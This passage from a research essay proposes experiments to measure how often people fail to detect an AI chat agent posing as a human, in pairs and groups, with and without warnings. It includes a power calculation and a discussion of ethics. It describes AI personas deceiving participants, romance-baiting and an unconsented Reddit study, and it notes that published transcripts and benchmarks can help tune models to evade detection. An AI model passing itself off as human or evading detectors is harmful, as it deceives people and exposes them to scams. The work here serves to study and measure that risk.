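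AI judges can still save work by narrowing down a long list of prompts before people test the best few. The tests with people are still needed to measure how many people a model deceives. A judge only has to rank prompts in roughly the order that people would. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 show some promise, since both were worse at recognising witnesses with a persona, just as people were. GPTZero would be a poor choice despite its higher accuracy, because the persona did not affect its results. Hager and colleagues' transcripts contain only one persona, so researchers would first have to check the rankings on a wider set.

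### A test with four conditions

The experiment with pairs and groups, each with and without a warning, would also be a better test of deception if researchers used one model and one prompt throughout and assigned people at random. Some pairs would consist of a person and the AI, and others of two people. Most groups would consist of two people and the AI, but some would be all human, to show how often people accuse one another of being an AI when none is present.

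Everyone would do the same short task, such as ranking supplies for survival. The warning that any partner might be an AI would come before the chat and include no number. Afterwards, everyone would answer an open question about whether anything had seemed unusual before judging each partner.

An agent can behave differently in a pair and in a group even with the same model and prompt. In ten minutes, someone in a pair will normally write more than someone in a group. Limiting the agent and the human partners to about a dozen messages each would remove most of that difference. The agent would also need the same rule for deciding when to speak in both settings, or its timing could reveal it as an AI in only one of them.

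The estimate of roughly 340 judgments of AIs and 340 of humans per condition comes from the variance of d′. If H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate and φ the height of the standard bell curve, n judgments of each kind give d′ a variance of approximately

[H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))²] / n

Suppose that the true d′ is 0.1 in one condition and 0.5 in another, and that people call 28% of humans AIs in both, as they did in the three-person chats without a warning. The hit rates are then 31% and 47%, and the expression in square brackets is about 3.5 in the first condition and 3.4 in the second. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be 2.8 times its standard error, so

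n = 2.8² × (3.5 + 3.4) / 0.4² ≈ 340

Other questions need different numbers.

| What the researchers want to detect | Judgments of AIs per condition, and as many of humans |
|---|---|
| d′ of 0.1 in one condition and 0.5 in another | 340 |
| A warning that raises d′ by 0.4 on average across pairs and groups | 170 |
| A warning that raises d′ by 0.4 more in groups than in pairs | 670 |
| A warning that raises d′ by 0.2 more in groups than in pairs | 2,700 |

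The last two rows need so many judgments because they compare one difference with another, and each of the four estimates adds its own error. An experiment with 340 judgments of each kind could show convincingly that a warning helps without settling whether it helps more in a group.

At 340, the experiment would need 340 people in each group condition and 680 in each pair condition, or about 2,040 in total, not counting the all-human groups. If the judgments of two people in the same chat have a correlation of 0.3, each group condition needs 1.3 times as many people, or about 440, for a total of roughly 2,240. That is large but feasible, since Zhao and colleagues recruited about 1,900 people for each of their two comparisons and used only one judgment from each person.

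This would give four scores for the same model. A developer worried about fake accounts in discussion groups would look mainly at the score for unwarned groups, and one worried about romance scams at the score for unwarned pairs, instead of guessing at either risk from a Turing test.

### Studying people without warning them

Studies are easier to run ethically when interrogators are warned about the AI. Everyone in Jones and Bergen's games knew that one of the two witnesses was an AI, and their university's ethics board approved the research. To study people who have not been warned, researchers have to hide the AI's presence, which they would normally disclose before asking for consent.

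A consent form that mentions AI would turn the unwarned condition into a warned one. Researchers can instead ask participants to accept that some details will stay hidden until the end of the study, without saying what those details are. They could also ask members of a research panel, months in advance, whether they would accept a study in which an AI might pose as a person. Those who agree could then be invited to many studies, most of them without an AI. They would have consented to this particular deception, but some might remember being asked, and people who agree may be more relaxed about AI than everyone else.

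After the chat, researchers should tell participants which partner was the AI and what its instructions were, and let them withdraw their data. Withdrawal is harder in a group than in a pair because other members may have replied to the person who withdraws. Researchers can delete that person's messages and judgments, but should decide beforehand whether to keep the rest of the chat in the analysis. They should also keep private who called whom an AI. People in the unwarned three-person chats called more than a quarter of their human teammates AIs, and most people would not like to hear that about themselves.

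An explanation afterwards can't undo what happened during the conversation. The contrarian agents in those chats made people feel less safe speaking up. Someone who has confided in a partner for a week, as in the romance-baiting experiment, may feel humiliated on learning that it was a machine. The experiment with four conditions could avoid most of this by using a polite agent and a ten-minute task that doesn't call for personal details. Its results would then be weaker evidence of what people notice when they are lonely or in love.

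Researchers cannot provide most of these protections in public forums. Nobody in the Reddit case had agreed to take part, and researchers have no way to find everyone who read a comment and explain it to them.

Debriefing also makes participants less suitable for later experiments, because someone who learns that a teammate was an AI will be more suspicious next time. They may also tell others. Zhao and colleagues excluded people who had taken part in an earlier study of the same kind. Experiments that don't warn participants about the AI need that rule even more, and recruiting everyone within a few days would leave less time for word to spread.

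Publishing the results of these tests could also help developers make AI harder to detect. Jones and Bergen released the full anonymised transcripts of their games, and Hager and colleagues used them to build a benchmark for detecting AI. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque used cues from the same transcripts to make models more humanlike. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train models on their benchmark to evade detection, and they have not published their detailed analysis of the judges' errors so that nobody can tune a system to it.
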